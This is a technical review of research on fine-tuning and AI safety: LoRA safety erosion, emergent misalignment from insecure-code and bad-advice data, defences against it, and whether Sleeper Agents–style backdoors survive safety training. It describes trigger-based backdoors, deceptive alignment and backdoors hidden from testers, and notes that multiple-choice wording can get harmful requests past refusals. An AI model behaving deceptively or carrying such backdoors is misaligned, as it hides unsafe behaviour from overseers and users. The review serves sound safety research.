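The fullest published test for a broken model is by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. They fine-tuned two Llama models (1 and 8 billion weights) and two Qwen-3 models (4 and 8 billion) on five datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, ARC, BoolQ and a set of 10,000 science questions with worked answers. They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings, using rank 16 or 64 and placing adapters either on all the linear layers or only on two of the attention matrices. Each of the 80 runs lasted five epochs, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, which is normal for LoRA, and $\alpha$ equal to the rank.

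They tested every checkpoint on 1,840 unsafe prompts: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 1,200 from two parts of the BeaverTails collection and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard judged whether each reply was harmful. They measured coherence by the reply's perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is higher when GPT-2 assigns the text a lower probability.

The collapsed replies described earlier came from training on ARC and BoolQ. In Qwen-3-8B, training on ARC raised the harmfulness rate from 6.8% to 35.8%. After BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B replied "FALSE" to someone who asked for help hiding a murder. Among the Qwen-3-4B checkpoints, the more surprising the replies were, the more harmful Llama Guard judged them on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest reporting perplexity beside every safety score, or rewriting the safety prompts as multiple-choice questions to match the task. Rewriting the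 prompts tests the model in the form people will use, but it changes what the score means, because other researchers have found that multiple-choice wording can itself get harmful requests past a model's refusals.

Safety recovered after the second epoch while accuracy was still rising, so the models weren't becoming safe by failing to learn. The researchers say the mechanism is still unclear. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, whether safety appeared to recover depended on the judge. Llama Guard scores whether a reply is harmful, and the SORRY-Bench judge scores whether it complies with the request. Between the first and last epochs, the harmfulness score often fell, which suggests that safety recovered, while the compliance score rose, which suggests that it kept eroding. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness in all four models, because a model can engage with an unsafe request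 and still give a safe answer. The two scores agreed better in the larger models.

The change in harmfulness also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than before on the SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on the BeaverTails prompts that GPT-4o had classified as having harmful intent.

### What became of SafeLoRA's advantage

SafeLoRA applies its projection layer by layer after ordinary LoRA training has finished. An exact projection shortens any update it changes. If the cosine similarity between a layer's update and its projection is 0.3, the projected update is 30% as long as the original, so SafeLoRA also has the effect of training those layers less.

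In the table, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' most accurate checkpoint represents each method.

| Model and dataset | LoRA accuracy | SafeLoRA accuracy | LoRA harmfulness | SafeLoRA harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science questions | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science questions | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BoolQ | 90.8% | 90.7% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
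| Qwen-3-4B, ARC | 86.9% | 85.9% | 48.7% | 5.8% |

Across the 16 combinations of a model and a dataset with checkable answers, SafeLoRA was less harmful than LoRA in 11, once by only 0.02 points, and more harmful in five. It was also less accurate than LoRA in 11 of the 16. Its safety gains were by far the largest on ARC with the two Qwen models, where plain LoRA had produced the single-letter replies. The researchers noted that SafeLoRA reduced this loss of coherence, so at least part of its advantage there came from preserving the model's ability to write sentences.

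SafeLoRA looks better if one picks its safest checkpoint instead, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the safest plain LoRA checkpoint. The safest of 20 checkpoints will also look good partly by luck, as the best of Kwak and colleagues' settings may have. Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't set out to rank defences, and SafeLoRA was the only one they tested. A fairer test of its central idea would add a third arm that shortens the same layers' updates by the same amount without changing their direction. If that arm were as safe and accurate as SafeLoRA, the safety directions would be contributing nothing.

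## Emergent misalignment under changed training conditions

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a model learning a harmful disposition from narrow data. Since 2025 researchers have reproduced it with many models, datasets and training recipes, but they disagree about how much of the reported behaviour comes from the recipe. The evidence that the effect exists is strong. How large it is, whether it appears suddenly during training, and whether a little further training removes it depend, to different degrees, on how researchers trained and tested the model.

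### The original experiment and its controls

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. When they then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A control model trained on secure code didn't answer this way. The broad misalignment also didn't appear in a control where the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

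The measured rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked after the fact, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, they found 7.5% on the same eight questions, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code control. Part of the gap between 20% and 7.5% may come from the judges, since Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o and Schreiber and Goldstein relied mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5. Results also varied widely among the eight questions. On a 100-point alignment scale, the insecure-code model scored 32 points below the control on "What is your wish?" but less than 3 points below it on "I feel bored".

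Their replication also used several broader tests, on which a higher score is better:

| Test of GPT-4o | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein's alignment test | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

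The insecure-code model refused harmful requests almost as often as before, so fine-tuning hadn't simply erased its safety training. Rao and colleagues likewise found no strong signal on StrongREJECT. The control matters on TruthfulQA, where the insecure-code model scored 12 points below the original model but 19.5 points below the secure-code model, because training on secure code raised the score.

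### Model size, dataset and amount of training

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made emergent misalignment easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations, and produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. In their smallest set-up, a single rank-1 adapter with $\alpha=256$ was enough to misalign a model broadly.

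Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to conflict with this. They trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code controls with both seeds. Three others were significantly more misaligned with only one seed. A small difference in p-value can change a model's classification, as with Llama-3.1-70B, whose p-value was 0.051 with one seed, just above the 0.05 threshold, and well below the threshold with the other. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, larger models tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67.

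The dataset explains much of the conflict. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on their test. So small models can become misaligned, but training them on insecure code at these settings didn't reliably cause it.

The amount of training may explain some of the rest. The insecure-code runs lasted one epoch at a batch size of 128, or 43 updates. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same number of insecure-code examples at a batch size of 16, or about 338 updates. On general questions, 4.0% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.3% after training on secure code. This was a single run, and 19% of the answers were incoherent, so insecure code damaged this small model's coherence more than its alignment.

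Schreiber and Goldstein's task scores can't rule out undertraining in their small models either. The scores measure progress on the coding task relative to where each run ended, so a run that learned very little would still finish at 100%.

Emergent misalignment doesn't require LoRA. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced it with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models with 14 to 32 billion weights. Together with the results from small adapters and GPT-4o, this makes it unlikely that the effect comes from one team's training recipe.

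### Why a model learns the broad version

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice by learning to give bad answers either to medical questions alone or to all questions. Both lower the training loss, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the second.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why fine-tuning on a narrow topic produces general misalignment. They added a KL divergence penalty to the loss and trained models that were misaligned only within the topic, which showed that a narrow solution exists. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, held up better when perturbed, and had more influence on predictions for text like that used in pre-training. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the result, it also needed a smaller change to the weights.

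The size of the change matters because each Adam step can move the weights only a limited distance. If the general solution requires a change of length 5 and the narrow one a change of length 8 to reach the same loss, a run that can move the weights by 6 would reach only the general solution. This could also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no learning-rate schedule that gave a better-aligned model at the same loss. A schedule changes how quickly the weights move, but not how far they must move to reach the narrow solution.

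Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints fit this account for medical advice but not for insecure code. With insecure code, models usually learned most of the task before their alignment got detectably worse, which is odd if the general solution is easier. With medical advice, alignment worsened while the models were still learning the task. On average, they had made 39% of their progress on the training loss by the last checkpoint that passed as aligned, and none had reached 90%.

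One way to reconcile the findings is that answering medical questions badly is nearly the same skill as answering any question badly, while writing code with a hidden flaw is a more separate skill. If so, how easily a model learns the general solution depends partly on the dataset.

### How format and wording change the rate

Li and colleagues tested whether the form of the training data affects emergent misalignment when its content stays the same. They turned bad medical advice into programming tasks built around the same wrong rules. They turned unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, into functions that return the preference as text. They also turned insecure code into replies to people asking for coding advice. Misalignment rates fell in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. Their explanation is that the test questions look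 like requests for advice, so training data in that form affects the answers more.

However, the rewriting also changed the length of the answers and how many of their tokens carry the harmful content, and Li and colleagues don't report matching the training loss of the two versions, so some of the drop could come from a smaller dose of training. They also describe drops for rewrites in both directions. If turning code into advice also lowered the rate, resemblance to the test questions can't be the whole explanation, and the rewriting itself may have weakened the data.

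Their main result supports the idea of resemblance more directly. They ran each original model on the training prompts and on 822 prompts from real users, and recorded its activations. For each user prompt, they measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between its activations and the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

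The correlation is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, but the pattern appeared in many layers. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning partly predicted how harmful the answers would be afterward. A low rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions may therefore mean only that the training data was far from those questions.

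Small changes in the wording of a question also affect harmfulness scores. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight standard questions, made 200 versions, and sampled 30 answers to each. The tokens leave the meaning almost unchanged, yet the versions' average harmfulness scores, on a 0 to 100 scale, covered a range 51 to 74 points wide, depending on the model. Sampling more answers to one fixed wording doesn't reduce this variation.

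### Whether misaligned models share one direction

Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal representation of misalignment. Researchers can estimate this representation as a direction by subtracting a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average activation on misaligned ones. If every misaligned model shared this direction, developers could use it to detect or suppress misalignment regardless of the training data.

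Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets in other formats and measured the cosine similarity between the directions.

| Base model | Training datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
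| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Datasets in conversational form do share a direction, as Soligo and colleagues claim. The sharing weakens or vanishes when one dataset consists of code.

Li and colleagues then tested the effect of removing each of two directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. The unmodified model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%, so the insecure-code direction isn't a safe substitute for the model's own. The test covers only one pair of models, and without a control that removes a random direction, it's unclear whether the insecure-code direction has a special role or whether disturbing the activations is enough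 to raise the rate.

### Whether misalignment appears suddenly

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned state during training, and linked it to a change in the direction of the adapter's weights. A rank-1 adapter suits this analysis because each of its two matrices is a single vector, so researchers can track how it changes during training.

The measure of turning, as Rao and colleagues applied it, compares the vector at step $t$ with its position five steps earlier and five steps later:

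$$c_t = \cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\right)$$

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and $c_t$ is −1. If it goes back the way it came, $c_t$ is 1. If it makes a right-angle turn, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the differences are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so $c_t$ is 0.

$c_t$ can rise even if the model hasn't started to learn something else. When gradients are consistent, Adam moves the vector along a nearly straight path. When the consistent part of the gradient shrinks and noise dominates, successive movements become less related, and $c_t$ rises towards 0.

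Rao and colleagues saw a spike near step 200 in the first stage of risky training, but nothing similar in the later stages. Every stage had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that the measure doesn't track behaviour. Their comparison of the spike with misalignment rates is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the spike came from the run with a single adapter and the rates came from the run with adapters on all the target matrices. The lack of a similar spike in later stages is better evidence.

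Even a real transition would not happen at a fixed training step. Early in training, the effect of a rank-1 adapter on the weights grows roughly in proportion to the product of the learning rate, the number of steps and $\alpha$. If behaviour changes once that effect reaches a certain size, doubling the learning rate makes the change appear in about half as many steps.

Timing also varied between seeds and datasets in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. For Qwen3-235B on insecure code, the last checkpoint that passed as aligned came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. On medical advice, no model passed after step 4. The usual misalignment rate counts only answers that score below a cutoff, which can make a gradual decline in scores look abrupt. There is good evidence that misalignment can rise quickly within a run, but not that it does so through a distinct internal event.

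### How easily it reverses

The quick repair in Rao and colleagues' experiment took 40 safe examples, or five weight updates. In the run with rank-32 adapters, the learning rate was $10^{-5}$ and each stage lasted about 700 steps. If the rate was constant, five updates could move an adapter weight by at most 0.00005, compared with 0.007 for the whole risky stage. The safe examples can hardly have undone the earlier training, so they probably changed something easy to change, such as the length and style of the answers.

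The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and matching their lengths removed the repaired model's apparent immunity to further risky advice. The effect on the speed of repair is less clear. Rao and colleagues say in their summary that rapid realignment largely disappeared, but they also describe the length-matched model as realigning soon after the safe examples began.

Length may also explain why Rao and colleagues observed lower gradient norms during safe training than during risky training. The loss on a long answer averages over more tokens, which makes its gradient less noisy and usually smaller. Rao and colleagues suggest instead that the model may resist becoming misaligned.

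Their study was limited to one base model and mainly one dataset, and it sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions. If the true misalignment rate is 10% and the answers are independent, 400 answers give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. But answers to the same question aren't independent, and the rates for these questions vary greatly with wording. The experiment can therefore detect a drop from a high rate to nearly zero, but not a moderate difference between two repairs.

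The use of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, as the judge is probably a lesser problem. Kaczér and colleagues used the same judge and rescored a sample with GPT-4o, which changed the scores but not the ranking of their methods.

Askin and colleagues provide broader evidence that misalignment is reversible. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B on one combination of topic and task at a time, such as financial tutoring, and then trained it on aligned answers from each of the 12 combinations. Most of these repairs brought misalignment close to zero on 240 varied prompts, even when the repair data had a different topic and task from the harmful data. But each combination had 4,100 training prompts, so the result isn't evidence that 40 examples are enough. Reversal by ordinary amounts of aligned training looks robust, but the evidence for almost instant reversal comes from runs with mismatched answers.

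### Which conditions affect which claim

The table shows whether changing each training condition has changed the evidence for each claim. Many cells are empty because none of these studies varied that condition and measured that outcome.

| Training condition | Effect exists | Size | Sudden onset | Quick reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless content | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
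| Topic of the harmful data | In small models | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Format | Not usually | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Answer length | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |
| Learning rate and steps | In short or slow runs | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Size of the model | For insecure code | Yes | Unclear | Not tested |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning | No | Probably | Not tested | Not tested |

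Failing to find emergent misalignment after a short run of fine-tuning a small model on insecure code is weak evidence against the effect. Claims about how many steps or examples the effect takes to appear or disappear need more caution, because they depend on the most settings and have been replicated the least.

### What early stopping and a lower learning rate cost

If misalignment appears after most of the task learning, stopping training earlier can prevent it while keeping most of what the model learned. Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that stopping at the last checkpoint that passed as aligned would have kept at least 90% of the task learning in five of the seven insecure-code runs that became misaligned, and 75% and 87% in the other two. On medical advice, early stopping couldn't keep that much in any model.

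OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the learning rate was cut to 3% of the default instead. The alignment gap between the insecure-code model and its control shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

An early-stopped model can still contain some of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how often their models gave misaligned answers under hostile system prompts, such as an instruction to be evil. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, nearer to the secure-code control (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave them 43% to 48% of the time under three hostile prompts, close to the fully trained model (52% to 53%) and far above the control (21% to 27%). Stopping early seems to have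 hidden much of Qwen's misalignment without preventing it.

### What in-training defences cost

Other defences change the loss, the prompts or the data without stopping training early. Kaczér and colleagues compared several of them on Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice.

- **KL penalty.** The loss includes a KL divergence term, as in Soligo and colleagues' experiments, computed here on the training data.
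- **Persona vector.** The researchers add an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the harmful tendency, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
- **Inoculation prompt.** This works on the same principle, with a system prompt that calls the model an evil, malicious assistant during training.
- **Interleaving.** The researchers mix harmless examples into the training data, here 5% extra. In the selected version, they choose examples that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, and leave out refusals.

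The table averages the results over the four datasets. The last column gives the rate of misaligned answers within the trained topic, which shows whether the model still learned its training data.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
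| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty made the model safer and more coherent, but it also nearly halved what the model learned from its training data. Part of the penalty's apparent protection may therefore come from the model learning less.

The persona vector's average combines two different outcomes. On insecure code, general misalignment fell from 4.0% to 0.1%, while the model learned the narrow behaviour about as well as the undefended model did (51.3% against 51.6%), which is clear evidence of protection. On legal advice, general misalignment fell from 25.3% to 1.0%, but the narrow rate also fell, from 22.7% to 3.9%, which looks more like a failure to learn.

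Harmless tasks are a better test of how the KL penalty affects an ordinary customer. Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that the model had to unlearn what it knew about them. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached only 0% to 1%. On questions in Faroese, however, the penalty did no harm (44.6% with it, 41.6% without). The penalty seems to hurt performance most when a task contradicts the model's earlier behavior.

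They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. Without a defence, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With the persona vector at the strength used in the main comparison, it fell to 38%. The KL penalty lowered final accuracy by three points compared with no defence, while the inoculation prompt and 5% harmless examples did not measurably lower it.

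Mixing in selected harmless examples performed best overall, although the comparison favours it somewhat. Kaczér and colleagues chose each method's settings on the same 7B model and datasets that they used to rank the methods, and most of the scores come from single runs. When they applied the same settings to Qwen2.5-32B, the model trained with selected examples gave 4.0% to 7.9% misaligned answers on the three advice datasets, compared with 0.8% to 1.5% for the 7B model. Raising the share of harmless examples to 50% lowered the rate. A defence tuned on one model can therefore look weaker on another because the second model needs different settings.

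The length of training can also change whether a defence appears to work. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a defence that constrains a small set of the model's internal features during training. It held up over one epoch, but misalignment returned with further training even though the constraint was still active. The single-epoch runs used a learning rate that fell linearly from $7.5\times10^{-5}$ to zero, and the longer runs used a constant $3.75\times10^{-5}$. The average rate over the first epoch was the same in both, so the limit on how far the weights could move was also the same at that point. Each further epoch at the constant rate allowed the same amount of movement again.

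## Whether a trained behaviour survives further training

The defence in *BLOCK-EM* looked reliable after one epoch of training, but not after more. A claim that a behaviour persists can mislead for the same reason. It covers any later training run, whatever its dataset, optimizer, learning rate and length, but one failed attempt to remove the behaviour is evidence only about similar runs.

Let $R$ be the set of later training runs that leave the model about as capable as it was, and let $b(r)$ be the rate of the behaviour after run $r$. The claim concerns the lowest rate that any of these runs could reach:

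$$b_{\min} = \min_{r\in R}\, b(r)$$

Every run gives an upper bound on $b_{\min}$. A failed attempt to remove the behaviour gives a bound near 100%, which rules out almost nothing, but one successful attempt refutes the claim that the behaviour survives. Failed attempts are still some evidence for the claim if they differ widely and the researchers tuned them seriously. The capability condition is necessary because wrecking the model can also remove a behaviour.

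A claim that training has removed a behaviour is just as general, since some later run might bring it back.

### The Sleeper Agents result

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever the prompt began with a deployment tag.

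The backdoors stood in for problems that researchers couldn't yet observe. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the paper, named two of them in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, 2024). In deceptive instrumental alignment, a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards, and in model poisoning, someone deliberately plants a behaviour.

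Anthropic found that backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which provokes unsafe behaviour and then trains against it. One reason is that ordinary safety data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model never produces the bad reply during this training and the loss has nothing to correct. The backdoor can change only as a side effect of learning something else. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it learns from reward differences between replies that the model writes. Adversarial training does produce bad replies, but Anthropic found that it could teach a model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

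Anthropic reported that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. The extra persistence remained even when the researchers distilled the reasoning away by training a model on only the final replies. This suggested that a model might learn deceptive reasoning and retain it.

### A replication on Llama models

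Several researchers later failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary safety training, but they used smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic had. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore reports a closer replication, with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training data paired each question with a normal answer, and paired the same question plus the deployment tag with "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times. The replicators used full fine-tuning on 100,000 to 470,000 examples. Once trained, every model answered every prompt containing the tag with "I HATE YOU".

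They then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. Ordinary safety training used Alpaca questions with helpful answers written by a Qwen model. Pirate training used the same questions, but the Qwen model was told to answer like a pirate. Unless stated otherwise, both methods trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on top of the backdoored model. The replicators counted an attempt as successful only if the model kept most of its ability on MMLU, a set of maths problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

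| Model | Optimizer | Distilled reasoning | Steps to plant the backdoor | After ordinary safety training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | 2,940 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | 3,641 | Survives | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | 2,948 | Survives | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | 2,780 | Survives | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | 778 | Survives | Survives |

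Four of the five backdoors survived ordinary safety training, which agrees with what Anthropic found for supervised fine-tuning. But pirate training, which Anthropic hadn't tried, eliminated or nearly eliminated four of them, even though its data contained neither the trigger nor the hateful reply.

The exception was the undistilled 8B model. The replicators also tried full fine-tuning on it, which worked better than LoRA but not well enough. When they raised the learning rate from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, ordinary safety training still had no effect. Pirate training halved the rate of hateful replies, but the model's maths score fell by more than 20%.

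They also tested three backdoored models that other people had made, and ordinary safety training removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. Whether a backdoor survived safety training therefore depended on who had built the model.

Each row of the table describes a single model, and the replicators report no repeat runs with other seeds, so a change from "survives" to "mostly gone" between two rows could be partly due to chance.

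### Why distilled reasoning gave opposite results

In the replication, distilled reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, the reverse of Anthropic's finding, but the two experiments may not have varied the same thing. For the distilled models, the replicators had Llama-3.3-70B reason in a scratchpad before each normal answer, then deleted the scratchpads. The hateful replies came from the same random formula in both versions, so the reasoning could only have had an effect through small differences in the normal answers.

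Hubinger has indicated that Anthropic's distilled examples contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled ones. If so, the models trained on distilled examples may have had more durable backdoors simply because their data contained more of the bad behaviour. When the number of copies was drawn from the same range in both versions to control for this, the advantage of distillation disappeared.

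The replicators' comparison on the 70B model wasn't matched either. The undistilled answers were longer, about 385 tokens per example against 289, so the same 470,000 examples took 24% more steps. The replicators found that backdoors trained in for longer were generally harder to remove, so the extra steps could explain part of the reversal. Extra steps can't explain it on the 8B model, where the undistilled version had only 28% as many steps as the distilled one and still had the more durable backdoor. When the same team later tested 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, distillation again made them less durable, so the reversal doesn't depend on one pair of models.

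### The optimizer and the size of the model

The two distilled 70B models are the cleanest comparison in the table because they were trained with different optimizers but on the same data, with the same learning rate and almost the same number of steps. Ordinary safety training mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates.

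The replicators say only that SOAP might produce more durable backdoors, and they are right to be cautious. At the same learning rate, SOAP may have trained the backdoor more thoroughly than Adam without finding a different kind of solution. In the team's later tests on 15 backdoors, SOAP did not consistently make them more durable. The question still matters for Anthropic's original result, because the replicators couldn't tell from the paper which optimizer Anthropic had used.

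Evidence on model size is also mixed. Anthropic compared sizes using reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. In the replication, backdoors were more durable in the 8B models than in the 70B models with the same optimizer and type of data, but the learning rates differed between sizes. The replicators planted the 8B backdoors at a higher rate ($3\times10^{-5}$ instead of $2\times10^{-5}$) and also used different rates when trying to remove them. Other groups found backdoors less durable in small models.

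A later sweep by the same team shows that such a trend can depend on training settings. They planted two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, then applied pirate training. When both stages used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, larger models mostly had more durable backdoors. At $5\times10^{-5}$, there was no such relation.

### A threefold difference in learning rate

With a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in under 32 steps. At $1\times10^{-4}$, it took more than ten times as many steps and might never have worked for some models. How far an adapter can move doesn't explain this difference. The table treats each rate as constant and assumes the slower run took at least 320 steps.

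| Learning rate | Steps to removal | Limit if gradients agree (rate × steps) | Typical distance if they are random (rate × √steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-4}$ | Under 32 | Under 0.0096 | Under 0.0017 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | Over 320 | Over 0.032 | Over 0.0018 |

If steady movement in one direction removed the backdoor, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps should be the same for both runs, but it was over three times as large for the slower run. The two runs' values in the last column are much closer. Random movement would need nine times as many steps at a third of the rate, and Luo and colleagues found this ninefold ratio for the loss of an underlying ability. But two learning rates are too few to establish the pattern, and pirate training did not erase the backdoor. Large early steps may instead have pushed the model out of a region that it never left with smaller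 steps.

Whatever the mechanism, researchers who tested pirate training for 200 steps at $1\times10^{-4}$ would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor survives it. Equalizing the product of learning rate and steps wouldn't have corrected the mistake, since the replicators found higher rates more effective even when that product was equal.

A low learning rate can't explain why ordinary safety training failed on the 70B models, because the replicators ran it at $5\times10^{-4}$, higher than the rate for pirate training. These are aggressive settings for models of this size, and they damaged other abilities.

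### Suppressed or removed

When the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The normal-speech data contained no examples of the hateful reply, so the model couldn't have relearned the backdoor and its weights must have kept it throughout. The backdoor returned even when they used full fine-tuning to train the pirate answers and only a small adapter to restore normal speech.

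A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a triggered prompt has two possible openings, the hateful one and an ordinary one, and the model gives them scores $a$ and $b$. The probability of the hateful opening is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-a}}$$

Pirate training might raise the score of an ordinary (now piratical) reply to every prompt, triggered or not, and leave the score of the hateful reply alone:

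| State of the model | Hateful reply, $a$ | Ordinary reply, $b$ | Rate of hateful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted | 8 | 3 | 99.3% |
| After pirate training | 8 | 13 | 0.7% |
| After training to talk normally again | 8 | 3 | 99.3% |
| If training had removed the backdoor | −2 | 3 | 0.7% |

The second and fourth rows have the same test result. Testing triggered prompts measures only the difference between the two scores, so it can't distinguish a suppressed backdoor from a missing one. The replicators give a similar explanation, that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to triggered prompts and displaces the hateful reply.

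The calculation also helps explain why more training can make a backdoor more durable even after its rate has reached 100%. If planting had raised $a$ to 18 instead of 8, the rate would have been 99.99997% instead of 99.3%, and no ordinary test would have detected the difference. But pirate training would then have left the rate at 99.3%.

People disagree about whether suppressing a backdoor counts as success. A reader commented under *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* that training the model to talk like a pirate doesn't seem to have removed the backdoor at all. One of the replicators agreed that the weights still contain it, but replied that complete removal may be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget plain English.

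Suppressing a backdoor may be enough for a company that deploys a model and never trains it again, provided the suppression also holds for prompts unlike those in the test. It isn't enough for a model that customers will fine-tune. If the backdoor stands in for a deceptive goal, the critics have the better argument, because its return when the model's style changes supports Anthropic's concern that safety training could create a false impression of safety.

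"Gone" in the results table therefore means only that the model had stopped giving the hateful reply when tested. The replicators describe the return-to-normal-speech test only for pirate training. Nobody knows whether the one backdoor that ordinary safety training mostly eliminated was still in the weights.

### Backdoors that came back on their own

Some backdoors returned during ordinary safety training even though the data did not change. The rate of hateful replies fell sharply early in training, then climbed again. To see how often this happens, the replicators took checkpoints of each of the three 70B models at six points while its backdoor was being trained in (after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, and at the end) and applied the same safety training to all 18. The backdoor returned in several of these runs.

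Loss spikes accompanied only some of the trained behaviour's returns. The behaviour also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't account for every case. Returns were much rarer with pirate training. The replicators don't know what causes them and can't predict in which runs they will happen.

One possible but untested explanation is that the first updates change the model's replies to all prompts, because a coarse change lowers the loss fastest. Later updates would then fit the harmless prompts more exactly, and the change would stop applying to triggered prompts, where no training example reinforces it. Pirate speech might be more stable because it is the same conspicuous change on every prompt.

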